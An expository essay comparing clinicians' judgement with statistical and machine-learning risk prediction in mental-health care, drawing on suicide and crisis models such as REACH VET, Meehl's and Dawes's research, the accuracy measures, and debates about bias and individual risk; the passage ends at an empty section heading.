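# Clinical judgement and algorithmic prediction in mental-health decisions

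## Clinical judgement, statistical prediction and how they come to disagree

Much of mental-health care depends on estimates about the future. A psychiatrist who discharges a patient expects the patient to be safe at home, and a community nurse with a long list has to decide whom to visit first. Clinicians can make such estimates in two ways. Clinical judgement is a clinician's own estimate or decision about a patient, formed from interview, observation, history and experience. Statistical prediction is a probability or risk class that a fixed or learned rule computes from recorded data. Risk tools that use artificial intelligence (AI) produce predictions of this kind. A risk score is the number or category computed for one patient.

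Hospitals with electronic records can now compute a risk score for every patient, so a clinician may open a chart and find a warning that her interview gave her no reason to expect. Psychiatrists, statisticians and lawyers disagree about whether she should follow the score or override it. Some would rely on the score, some on the clinician's judgement, and some on a combination of the two. Others think services should stop allocating care by predicted risk.

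### Inputs, process and outputs

A statistical model uses data the health system has already coded. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* describes a typical model, which predicts suicide attempts and suicide deaths in the 90 days after an outpatient visit. Its builders used data from nearly 20 million visits by almost 3 million patients of seven US health systems. For each visit, the model could use up to five years of history: age, neighbourhood income, diagnoses, earlier attempts and injuries, emergency and inpatient care, and psychiatric drugs.

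A psychiatrist works with a handful of facts, not hundreds of variables, but she can use anything that comes up, such as a long pause before an answer, a call from a worried sister, or a job lost last week that nobody has coded. Clinicians also do more than count risk factors. According to *Suicide risk assessment*, a paper on how far anyone can predict suicidal behaviour, therapists rely on a complex overall impression and would not base an assessment on one or two items. Very little of what patients and families report, or of what those reports mean in context, is recorded in coded fields, but Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* that psychiatry depends unusually heavily on both.

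The two methods also combine information differently. A fitting procedure sets the variables' weights to best match the outcomes in past records, and it can allow for variables that matter only in combination with others. Once the weights are set, patients with identical coded data get identical scores. A clinician uses theory and rules of thumb to decide which facts matter for a particular patient. For instance, she may not be much reassured by a patient's lack of suicidal thoughts if his last attempt was unplanned.

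The model gives one probability for one outcome over one period, whereas the clinician explains what is driving the risk, what could make it worse and what treatment might change. A probability does not explain these things, because the model uses associations whether or not they are causal. For example, a drug that doctors prescribe to people in danger can raise the predicted risk even if it protects them.

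Clinical judgement and statistical prediction overlap. Clinicians write the records from which the models learn, and the strongest predictors in published suicide models are still recorded diagnoses, treatments and past self-harm. Any advantage the models have therefore comes mostly from calculation, because they use few facts that a careful reader of the chart could not find. Structured professional judgement falls between the two methods, with the clinician rating a fixed list of risk factors and then making the final judgement without a formula. Language models could also narrow the gap, and *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* tests whether they can identify risk from the free text of clinical notes.

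### The decisions at stake and the tools in use

A score could inform almost any psychiatric decision, including how to respond to a risk of suicide or violence, whom to watch for relapse or crisis, whom to admit or discharge, when to detain or treat someone against their will, and which antidepressant to try, but most of the effort has gone into suicide risk. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, a study of models that predict depression, lists it as one of the few areas of mental health where researchers are actively developing and testing machine learning.

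The largest programme in routine use is REACH VET, run by the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health service for US veterans. Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) describe how it works in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. Once a month, the software estimates every patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days. Patients in the top 0.1%, about 6,800 a month in 2021, receive extra outreach, and the rest get care under the VHA's ordinary guideline. In September 2025, officials told lawmakers that a revised version had gone into effect, with new risk factors including military sexual trauma and violence from a partner (Government Executive, 2025). The revised version uses 650 predictors and the records of more than 7 million veterans, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention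 to complex patients*.

Outside the VHA, routine use is patchier. HealthPartners, a health system in Minnesota, put the 90-day model into its health plan's care management in 2019. In *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues (2025) describe a trial at HealthPartners and two other US systems to test whether the model helps in ordinary psychiatric clinics. Clinics switch the model on in random order, and the researchers compare rates of suicide attempts before and after. For emergency departments, the debate is already about whether hospitals should have to use such scores to keep their accreditation, as in Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?*

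England has taken a different approach to suicide. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines, advises against using prediction models to forecast whether people who have harmed themselves will do so again, and newer guidance from NHS England repeats the advice. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, criticises the evidence behind the NICE recommendation for including only two studies. English services have been more open to predicting crises. Patel, Oram and colleagues (2022) present a tool for this in *Derivation and Validation of the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)*. It was developed on data from six NHS trusts and ranks patients by their chance of needing a psychiatric bed or a crisis team within 28 days. Some of its developers worked for the vendor.

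More has been published about a similar model from Birmingham. Garriga, Mas and colleagues trained it on the records of 17,122 patients to predict the start of a crisis within 28 days, then showed its predictions to four community teams for six months (*Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, 2022).

For the remaining decisions the published tools are mostly research:

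- **Violence and other incidents on wards.** *The development of early warning scores or alerting systems* reviews models that predict adverse events in psychiatric patients, and Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events*, evaluate a newer one on past records.
- **Relapse and discharge.** Lieslehto, Tiihonen and colleagues (2025), in *Relapse risk prediction in patients with first-episode bipolar disorder*, developed a relapse model and checked it on outside data. *Predicting One-Year Psychiatric Rehospitalization Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning Methods* uses clinical text to predict who will return to hospital.
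- **Compulsory admission.** *Impact and predictive modeling of risk factors for involuntary psychiatric admissions* reports a model from a single Romanian hospital.
- **Choice of antidepressant.** *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Nursing Practice*, a review, lists several studies that try to predict who will recover from depression. That is a step short of choosing a drug for an individual.

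### How to measure a prediction

Six measures recur in this literature, and the Birmingham crisis model supplies a number for most of them.

The base rate is the share of a group in which the outcome occurs within a stated period. A crisis began within 28 days in an average of 4.0% of cases in the Birmingham data, and suicide is much rarer than that.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the method had marked as high risk. The Birmingham model's sensitivity was 58%, so it missed 42 of every 100 crises.

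Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the method marked as low risk. Here it was 85%, so the method gave a false alarm for 15 of every 100 patients who stayed well.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people marked as high risk who go on to have the outcome. The two Birmingham figures imply a PPV of about 14% at a base rate of 4%. Most alarms are false because the patients who stay well far outnumber those who do not.

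AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome was ranked above one who does not. Ranking people at random scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The Birmingham model scored 0.797.

Calibration is the match between predicted and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 200 patients a 5% risk, about 10 of them will have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, and it may lose its calibration when used in a new setting. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, found that their model performed unequally across clinical settings, and concluded that hospitals need to recalibrate and update such models before using them in new settings.

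Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all depend on the threshold between high and low risk. REACH VET flags only one patient in a thousand, so its sensitivity for suicide is 2.2%, as Meerwijk and colleagues note; nearly all suicides occur among patients it does not flag. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* puts the programme's PPV for death by suicide at 0.05%, or one in 2,000 flagged patients. A lower threshold would identify more of the patients who die by suicide, but staff would have to follow up many more people. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) regard the preoccupation with such figures as a mistake and think models should report a probability, with the threshold set according to the clinical context.

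The same measures apply in principle to clinicians, but clinicians seldom record their estimates in a form that anyone can later check against what happened.

### Four combinations and two cases

The model and the clinician can each classify a patient as high or low risk, so there are four possible combinations. Stumbo and colleagues expect to see all four in their trial clinics.

| | Clinician rates the risk high | Clinician rates the risk low |
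|---|---|---|
| **Model score high** | Agreement. The danger may be new to the service, or the patient may already be in treatment for it. | Disagreement, as in Case A below. |
| **Model score low** | Disagreement, as in Case B below. | Agreement. This covers most patients. |

Clinicians' risk ratings often differ from the model's when the score is high. Every two weeks the four Birmingham teams received a list of the 25 patients whom the model ranked highest, and they rated each patient's risk themselves. They rated 38% of these cases low risk and 13% high risk, but recorded outright disagreement with the model in only 7%. One likely reason is that a high rank does not imply a high probability, so a nurse can accept that a patient belongs near the top of the list and still think, correctly, that a crisis in the next four weeks is unlikely.

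Two invented patients will serve as illustrations of the two kinds of disagreement.

**Case A.** A woman comes to a routine outpatient appointment. The clinic's model places her in the top 1% of patients for predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days. Her record contains an overdose three years ago, two emergency visits in the past year and a recent change of medication. She denies suicidal thoughts and talks about her plans for the summer. Her psychiatrist, who has known her for years, rates her risk as low.

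The psychiatrist may be wrong. Stumbo and colleagues list reasons why a patient might deny a real risk: she may not believe she is in danger, may be ambivalent, or may be hiding it on purpose. The model may also be wrong about her, since an old overdose stays in the record however much her life has improved. Or neither may be wrong. The top 1% is a rank, and because attempts are rare, most people in it will not make one within 90 days. The psychiatrist may also have been thinking about this week, while the score covers 90 days.

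**Case B.** A man arrives at an emergency department at night because his brother insisted. The hospital has almost no record of him, and the model rates his risk as low. He gives short, flat answers and cannot say what he will do tomorrow. The clinician believes he is in danger.

The thin record here is a reason to distrust the score. When the Birmingham patients had no new information on file for a year or more, the model's AUC fell from 0.797 to 0.617, not far above chance. That model predicted crises in people already known to a mental-health service, so the figure does not apply exactly to a stranger in an emergency department, but sparse data is a problem in both settings. The clinician, meanwhile, may be reacting to the effects of exhaustion or drink, which will look different by morning. Madeira and colleagues worry that a number can seem objective, and that staff may disregard a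 patient who reports worsening suicidal thoughts because a system has labelled him low risk.

### What a mistake costs

Patients can die when clinicians miss a risk. The National Confidential Inquiry, which studies suicides among mental-health patients, counted 18,602 such deaths in the UK and Jersey between 2013 and 2023. Nearly half of these patients had been in contact with a service in the week before they died. *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians had judged the immediate risk to be low or absent at the final contact in 81% of cases.

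That percentage shows that a low rating does not guarantee safety, but it covers only patients who died. It leaves out patients whom clinicians rated low risk and who lived, and those whom they rated high risk and perhaps saved. In England in 2023, the suicide rate among people in contact with mental-health services was 35.5 per 100,000, or about one in 2,800. A clinician who rated all of them low risk would have been right almost every time without helping any of those who died.

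A score can increase missed risks as well as reduce them. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* reports the critics' fear that clinicians unaware of a model's low sensitivity will take "false reassurance" from a low score and withhold treatment, which is the danger in Case B.

False alarms also cause harm, though it is less visible. The same critics object to exposing many patients who would never have died by suicide to "excessive intrusion or coercion". A patient detained on a mistaken estimate loses their liberty for a time and may no longer be willing to tell a doctor the truth, which the next assessment depends on. Patients and clinicians also worried that Stumbo and colleagues' model could lead to coercion. In the trial, a flag prompts an assessment, and the clinician decides on treatment.

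The harm a false alarm does depends on how the service responds. If the psychiatrist in Case A asks a few more questions and brings the next appointment forward, a false alarm wastes an hour and perhaps causes some awkwardness. But a score in the top 1% is far too weak a basis for admitting the woman against her will.

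## The case for following the statistical prediction

The claim that a clinician should usually defer to a formula is much older than electronic records. Researchers were testing statistical predictions of parole outcomes in the 1920s, and in 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed such work in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He found about 20 studies in which clinicians and a formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as success on parole and response to shock therapy, and the clinicians were not clearly more accurate in any of them.

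Meehl, himself a psychotherapist, credited clinicians with unique abilities in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956), though he doubted that these would show in plain prediction. Grove's review of Meehl's contribution, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), describes his treatment of clinical reasoning as even-handed. The results still surprised the profession, because psychologists had introduced statistical predictions as a minimum that any experienced clinician ought to beat. According to *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), they turned out to be the upper limit of clinicians' accuracy.

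### Why a rule should do better on the same facts

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, distinguish the two methods by how they combine data, whatever the source of the data. A clinician combines the data in her head, while a statistical rule combines them in a way fixed beforehand. A formula can therefore include an interviewer's impression if the interviewer records it as a rating, and a clinician can interpret a test score as she sees fit. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), an earlier article by the same three psychologists, sets two conditions for a fair comparison. Both methods should use the same data, and the rule should be tested on new cases, because any rule looks good on the cases used to build it.

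Under those conditions, the clinician starts at a disadvantage. Suppose that 1,000 past patients had identical coded facts and that 300 of them returned to hospital within a year. A rule that predicts "no return" for every new patient with the same facts will make 30 errors per 100 patients. A clinician who predicts "return" for some of them, with no further information, will be wrong in about 70% of those cases. She can do better than the rule only if she has information that it lacks.

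Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a modern justification of Meehl's finding based on statistical decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. His argument requires a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and success measured only on average over many cases. Predicting readmission within a year or a suicide attempt within 90 days meets these conditions, but answering an open-ended question such as "What is going on with this patient?" does not.

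Clinicians predict less accurately than they could, first because they are inconsistent. A rule gives the same facts the same weight every time, but a clinician may not. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study Goldberg published in 1970, in which 29 clinical psychologists looked at the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic, in the diagnostic terms of the time. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, copying the weight he or she seemed to give each of the 11 test scores. For 26 of the 29, the formula predicted the later diagnosis better than the psychologist had, although it used no extra information and was only more consistent.

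People also give too much weight to vivid cases. If a psychiatrist discharges a cheerful patient who dies the same week, the psychiatrist will remember that death at every later discharge, more readily than the hundreds of cheerful patients who lived. Dawes describes people arguing from such cases by saying "I knew someone once who..." and then giving an exception to the formula.

The third weakness of clinical judgement is poor feedback. If a psychiatrist admits a man because she fears he will kill himself, and he survives, she cannot tell whether the admission saved him or he was never going to attempt suicide. If she sends him home and he moves to another city, she may hear nothing. Dawes makes a similar point about admissions officers, who feel vindicated when a student they chose does well, though good teaching may be the reason. He recommended that clinicians record their predictions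 before the outcome, so that they would remember their failures as easily as their successes. A statistical model has an advantage because its builders fit it to the outcomes of thousands of patients. It still has part of the problem, because those patients were in treatment too, and a patient whom treatment saved appears in the data only as one who did not die.

Statistical prediction still needs clinicians. Dawes thought people were good at choosing what to look for and coding what they found, but poor at combining it. He cites a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors coded features of the biopsies and then rated overall severity. Their ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival when combined by a regression,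 the standard method of fitting weights to data.

### Equal weights against an inconsistent expert

Dawes showed that even a crude sum of the predictors can predict better than an expert, and that much of the formula's strength does not come from finding the best weights.

The calculation needs one measure, the correlation, which here runs from 0 for no relation between two quantities to 1 for a perfect one. Take three facts from a patient's record and put them on a common scale. Suppose that they correlate 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with the outcome, and 0.2 with one another. Dawes gives the correlation between their plain sum and the outcome as

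sum of the separate correlations ÷ √(M + M(M − 1)r)

where M is the number of facts and r is their average correlation with one another. With these numbers it comes to 0.9 ÷ √(3 + 6 × 0.2), or 0.44. The best possible weights, which lean on the strongest fact, would raise it only to 0.47.

An expert may know the best weights but apply them unevenly. If her ratings correlate 0.8 with those she would give by always following her own policy, and her departures from it are random, her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.47, or about 0.37. The plain sum is then more accurate than she is, even though she understands the facts better than the person who added them up. To match it, she would have to be consistent enough that two independent sets of her ratings of the same files correlated at about 0.89.

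The argument depends a good deal on her departures being random. If she sometimes departs because of things that are not in the file, and she is right about them, the calculation underestimates her judgement.

Dawes and his colleague Corrigan had run this comparison on real data. For each data set, they also generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes reports the correlations with the true outcome shown below.

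| What was to be predicted | Judges, on average | Formulas copying the judges | Random weights, on average | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

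Equal weights and random weights both beat the average judge in every row. Random weights also matched or beat the copies of the judges in every row but the first, which suggests that the judges' expertise lay in knowing which facts mattered and in which direction. Any reasonable set of weights gives similar answers. Even when two facts are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double correlates at 0.80 with one that counts the second double.

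Only the first row concerns psychiatric patients, and its results differ from the rest. Equal weights predicted modestly better than the psychologists, and fitted weights predicted much better. Sample size probably explains the difference. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per variable to beat equal weights reliably. The psychiatric study had 78 per variable, while the study of grades had only nine. The last row is also less reliable than it looks, because the admissions committee's figure of 0.19 is based on only 23 students.

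Today's suicide-prediction models use data from millions of visits, which is plenty for fitting weights. But while Dawes's results support using rules over unaided judgement, they give no reason to prefer a complicated rule to a simple one.

### The two meta-analyses

By 1989 Dawes, Faust and Meehl could cite nearly 100 comparisons, and the statistical method had equalled or beaten the clinicians in almost all of them. Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimated the size of the advantage.

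Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies from medicine, psychology, education and other fields. On average, statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate. Statistical methods won clearly in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. Meehl, who favoured statistical prediction, put the clinicians' share slightly lower, at no more than 5%, in the 1996 preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In Grove's review, the statistical advantage held regardless of the judges' experience. Clinicians did comparatively worse when the data included an interview, which counts against the view that interviews are where clinicians do best.

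Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at predictions by mental-health practitioners, so their figures are more relevant to a psychiatric clinic. They found 67 studies from 56 years of research, yielding 92 comparisons. Statistical methods were "somewhat" more accurate overall. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 of the comparisons, the advantage was 13%. For violent or criminal behaviour it was 17%, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*. The advantage also varied with the setting, the kind of formula, and how much information the practitioners and the formulas had.

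These differences are real but moderate, and many individual studies found the two methods about equally accurate. The percentages average over studies that measured accuracy in different ways, so "13% more accurate" does not mean 13 more correct decisions per 100 patients. Neither average is an estimate for suicide. For violence, more recent comparisons also favour risk tools over unaided judgement, but Viljoen and colleagues reviewed nine earlier systematic reviews because the quality of the evidence behind the confidence in these tools was unclear.

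Supporters of the statistical method consider a formula that only matches experts' accuracy nearly as good as one that exceeds it, because a formula costs less than an expert's time. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go furthest, concluding that experts would sometimes do better to hand their cases to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve".

### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a formula can be plainly wrong about an individual. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives Professor X a 90% chance of going to the cinema that night. The family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible sociologist would then abandon the 90% estimate. Broken legs are so rare that none appeared in the several hundred cases the sociologist used to build the equation, so it has no term for them.

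Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a statistical rule find too many "broken legs", or exceptional facts that justify an override, though most clinicians would say such exceptions are common. As a result, their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. They cited a study by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A statistical rule identified 83% of new cases correctly, while experienced clinicians identified 58% from the same data and 75% when they could also see the rule's answer. Seeing the answer helped the clinicians a great deal, but they would have been more accurate if they had copied it.

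The arithmetic of overriding explains why. Suppose that a rule gives the right answer for 80 patients out of 100 and that a clinician reverses it for 20. If she picks those 20 with no special insight, the rule was right about 16 of them. She corrects four errors and makes 16 new ones, and accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. Overriding raises accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases she chooses to reverse, and the better the rule, the harder such cases are to find. (The break-even point moves when one kind of error is much worse than the other, as it is with suicide.)

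The professor's broken leg passes this test easily, because anybody can verify the fracture and predict that he will stay at home without a theory of his personality. Exceptions in psychiatry are rarely so clear. In Case A, the psychiatrist is reassured because her patient denies suicidal thoughts and has plans for the summer. Both facts are common, and many patients who later attempt suicide would have presented in the same way. A researcher could count how many. Someone who follows Meehl would therefore still accept the score and carry out whatever further assessment the clinic requires at that score.

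In Case B, however, the hospital has hardly any record of the man, so the rule and the clinician use different information. Meehl's evidence therefore gives no reason to prefer the low score, and a supporter of the statistical method can tell her to override it without being inconsistent.

Clinicians may also reject a formula because its mistakes are easier to see than their own. Goldberg had derived a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis, and nobody had found a clinician who could beat it. Dawes once saw it in use at a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which dropped it because it made obvious errors. That is a poor reason to drop a formula unless the staff who took over made fewer errors overall.

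When places are limited, making an exception for one person takes a place from another. Dawes noticed that a university which admits an applicant with a low score because of a special talent turns away one with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Similarly, if a crisis team has room for 25 patients and a nurse moves someone up the list on a hunch, someone else loses their place, usually without anybody having gone to see them.

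### Objections to the comparisons

The psychologist Robert Holt spent years disputing Meehl's reading of the evidence. In 1958 he complained that many studies had compared a carefully developed formula with what he called "naive" clinical prediction, in which clinicians had to guess at unfamiliar outcomes from whatever data the researcher gave them. They could not study the task first or choose what to measure. In 1970 he criticised the details of several studies and suggested that prediction may not be a very important part of clinical work, whose real aim is to understand the patient.

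Dawes replied briefly to the second point that understanding differs from prediction but ought to bring some ability to predict. On the first, supporters could cite Sawyer's 1966 review, which included studies where clinicians had interviews or other material that the formula did not, and still found no sign that the clinicians had an advantage. This is a good answer to the complaint that researchers gave clinicians too little information. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the task, because a psychiatrist in a clinic asks her own questions and changes her mind as the answers come in, and few of the experiments allowed that.

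Others wondered whether the researchers had picked poor clinicians. In Goldberg's study, only five of the 29 psychologists beat the equal-weights formula, and none beat the fitted one. Dawes wrote in 1979 that the critics had not produced better judges, or outcomes on which judges did better, in 25 years.

In 2004 Westen and Weinberger raised a subtler objection. They argued that the debate had confused two meanings of "clinical", which can refer to observing patients or to combining the observations. Clinicians may be poor at combining observations and still be excellent at making them. A skilled interviewer's impressions, recorded on a proper rating scale, can be among the best data a formula uses, in which case clinicians deserve some of the credit for the success of "statistical" prediction. Ægisdóttir and colleagues cite Westen and Weinberger's example of a clinician who expresses a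 sense that a client might be suicidal as a number, which a formula then combines with other data.

Defenders of the statistical method can accept nearly all of this, because Dawes and colleagues had already defined the dispute as one about combining data. In one early study, an equation predicted response to shock therapy from rather vague impressions of the kind that psychiatrists form every day. It still did markedly better than the staff, even though the staff also helped to judge who had recovered. The objection does apply to some current systems, though. A model that uses only coded records omits the clinician's observations, which, on Westen and Weinberger's argument, may be some of the best evidence available.

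A final objection is that the formulas also predict poorly. One university dean told Dawes that Dawes's formula for choosing graduate students correlated only 0.4 with later success and the committee's judgement 0.2, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in students' success and the committee for 4%. He thought the dean was assuming that somebody could predict the other 84%. Defenders of suicide-prediction models can similarly reply that a low positive predictive value does not show that a clinician would do better.

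### Bias in models and in clinicians

The newest argument for the statistical side concerns fairness. In a 2019 essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued that algorithms still compare favourably with human judgement, even though models learn from records of past care and can reproduce the prejudice that shaped it.

Sendhil Mullainathan has studied bias in both people and algorithms. To detect it in employers, he and Marianne Bertrand had to send out thousands of invented CVs that differed in the applicant's name and count the replies. They could show that employers as a group favoured white-sounding names, but not which employer had done so in which case, and there was no obvious remedy. Years later he, Ziad Obermeyer and others examined software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. They needed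 only existing records to show that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. This happened because the software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and health systems spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Predicting illness instead of cost removed most of the bias.

When the VHA revised REACH VET, the new risk factors applied to every patient at the next monthly run. A training course could not change the habits of thousands of clinicians as evenly or as quickly.

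Outsiders can inspect a model only if they have access to it and its data, and vendors often keep both private. Some of the outcomes that models predict are also biased. If police and doctors are quicker to detain Black patients, a model that predicts detention will be accurate by every measure in its own records, and an auditor who trusts those records will find nothing wrong. The audit of the care software succeeded because the researchers had measures of illness to compare with cost. Psychiatry has few comparable measures because most of its outcomes, from diagnosis to readmission, are partly clinicians' decisions.

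## The case for leaving the decision to the clinician

People who would leave decisions to clinicians start from the fact that the main evidence in psychiatry is what patients say. They argue that much of this evidence never reaches coded records, and that a score can displace the patient's own account. They also argue that a statistic about a group may not settle what is true of one person, that models learn from records that reflect clinicians' past habits, and that a decision involves more than a prediction.

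These arguments support two conclusions: that clinicians predict better than models, and that clinicians should decide even if models predict better. Evidence against the first does not refute the second.

### Evidence that never reaches the record

Some software explains a diagnosis by highlighting part of an image. If it diagnoses a collapsed lung but highlights the shoulder, a doctor can see the mistake. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, contrast this with a suicide model that gives "history of suicidality" as the reason for a high score. A clinician can't tell from that explanation whether the history matters to the patient now, and has to ask. The patient may say that the attempt was connected to a marriage that ended years ago, or that he thinks about trying again every night.

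Diagnostic codes also leave out a great deal. Some scientists and clinicians think two people can receive the same psychiatric diagnosis without sharing any symptoms.

Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors at one US health system in early 2022, and some raised similar points. One psychiatrist doubted that an algorithm would recognise as well as a person when its advice did not suit a patient. A family doctor worried about colleagues who would ignore "the other aspects of the patient that aren't going into the algorithms". But psychiatrists also talked about their own limits. One hoped that AI would make up for limited attention and working memory, and the group as a whole was cautiously optimistic. The doctors were responding to hypothetical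 cases, so the interviews show what they expect and value, not whether knowing the context makes their predictions more accurate.

Grove's finding that clinicians did comparatively worse with interview data gives some reason to doubt that it does. Patients also withhold information. According to *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, people familiar with psychiatric services become reluctant to report psychotic symptoms because reporting them can lead to detention and forced medication. The woman in Case A may have a similar reason for denying suicidal thoughts.

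The argument is strongest when a patient discloses something new and specific. If a man tells a nurse that he gave his dog away this morning because he will not be around to feed it, no coded record contains that fact, and its meaning is plain. The argument is much weaker when the clinician has only a general impression that the patient seems well.

Language models that read clinical notes can use only what the writer thought worth recording. Software now writes some of these notes, and Madeira and colleagues warn that it may drop qualifications or turn a patient's story into confident diagnostic shorthand. A model trained on such notes would learn from a less faithful record of what the patient said.

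### From a group to one patient

A risk score depends on an inference that *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* (2024) sets out in three steps, using depression as the example:

1. A certain proportion of patients with features X have depression.
2. This patient has features X.
3. Therefore the probability that this patient has depression equals that proportion.

The last step is open to doubt, because the patient may have other features that make depression much more or much less likely.

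In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke tried to measure this doubt for tools that predict violence by offenders and forensic patients. One was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts people into nine categories. In the fifth, 41 of 116 people (35%) had been violent again, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the group. (A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample, by a method that captures the true figure in 95% of samples.) For any one person in the category, they gave an interval of 3% to 91%. They concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

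They obtained the wider interval from a standard formula for proportions, published by Wilson in 1927. The formula needs the number of people observed, and they entered 1 in place of 116. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, show what this does when the reoffending rate stays at 13%:

| People observed | Reoffenders among them | 95% interval from the formula |
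|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (hypothetical) | 13,000 | 12.8% to 13.2% |
| 107 (real sample) | 14 | 8% to 21% |
| 10 (impossible) | 1.3 | 3% to 44% |
| 1 (impossible) | 0.13 | 0% to 84% |

A person either reoffends or does not, so nobody can observe a rate of 0.13 in one person. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, had already objected that the formula is meaningless when the estimate comes from many people but the calculation assumes one. Assuming a smaller sample makes the estimate for the group less precise, but does not turn it into an estimate for one of its members.

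Imrey and Dawid also explain why a better formula would not fix the argument. They imagine one population in which everyone has a 60% chance of reoffending, and another in which 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If a researcher draws two people at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that only one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. Researchers with one outcome per person therefore cannot tell how much risk varies among people with the same score. To find out, they would have to observe each person many times, as they can with migraines or epileptic seizures. Without such data or further assumptions, they cannot calculate a valid interval, wide or narrow, for one person's own risk.

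Hart, Michie and Cooke illustrated their method with a card game in which the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. For a single deal, their formula gave an interval of 12% to 99%, but the chance of winning is exactly 75% because a quarter of the pack is diamonds. The player doesn't know which card will come up but does know the probability, which is useful to anyone who has to bet. Mossman and Sellke make the same point about confinement, arguing that a decision-maker who has set a risk threshold does best to confine someone if the estimated risk is above it and not if it is below, even if the estimate is imprecise. Imrey and Dawid note that if decisions required a precise figure for each individual's own risk, every method of risk assessment would have to be abandoned, including clinical judgement.

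The statistical version of the argument therefore fails, but the three-step inference still has a weakness. Imrey and Dawid call a score "individualized" rather than individual because it is an average for people who share certain recorded features. A clinician who knows something else about the patient may have good reason to depart from it. Imrey and Dawid say that evidence, not philosophy or statistical method, must settle whether such departures improve on the score.

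In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) surveys possible meanings of the term and finds it philosophically problematic but still usable. On the approach he finds most promising, an individual's risk is relative to a body of information and has no absolute value. In Case A, then, the model's and the psychiatrist's figures could differ without either being a mistake, because they are based on different information about the woman.

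A better reason for doubt is that the score may have been developed on a population unlike the hospital's own patients. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* found that the share of "high risk" patients who became violent varied substantially, even when the same tool had classified them. Rates were higher where violence was more common in the population. The review concludes that assessors should not attach a fixed probability to a risk category unless they know the local base rate. The remedy is to recalibrate the score, as with Walsh and colleagues' suicide model, and an imported score deserves distrust until the hospital has done so.

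### Scores and the patient's own account

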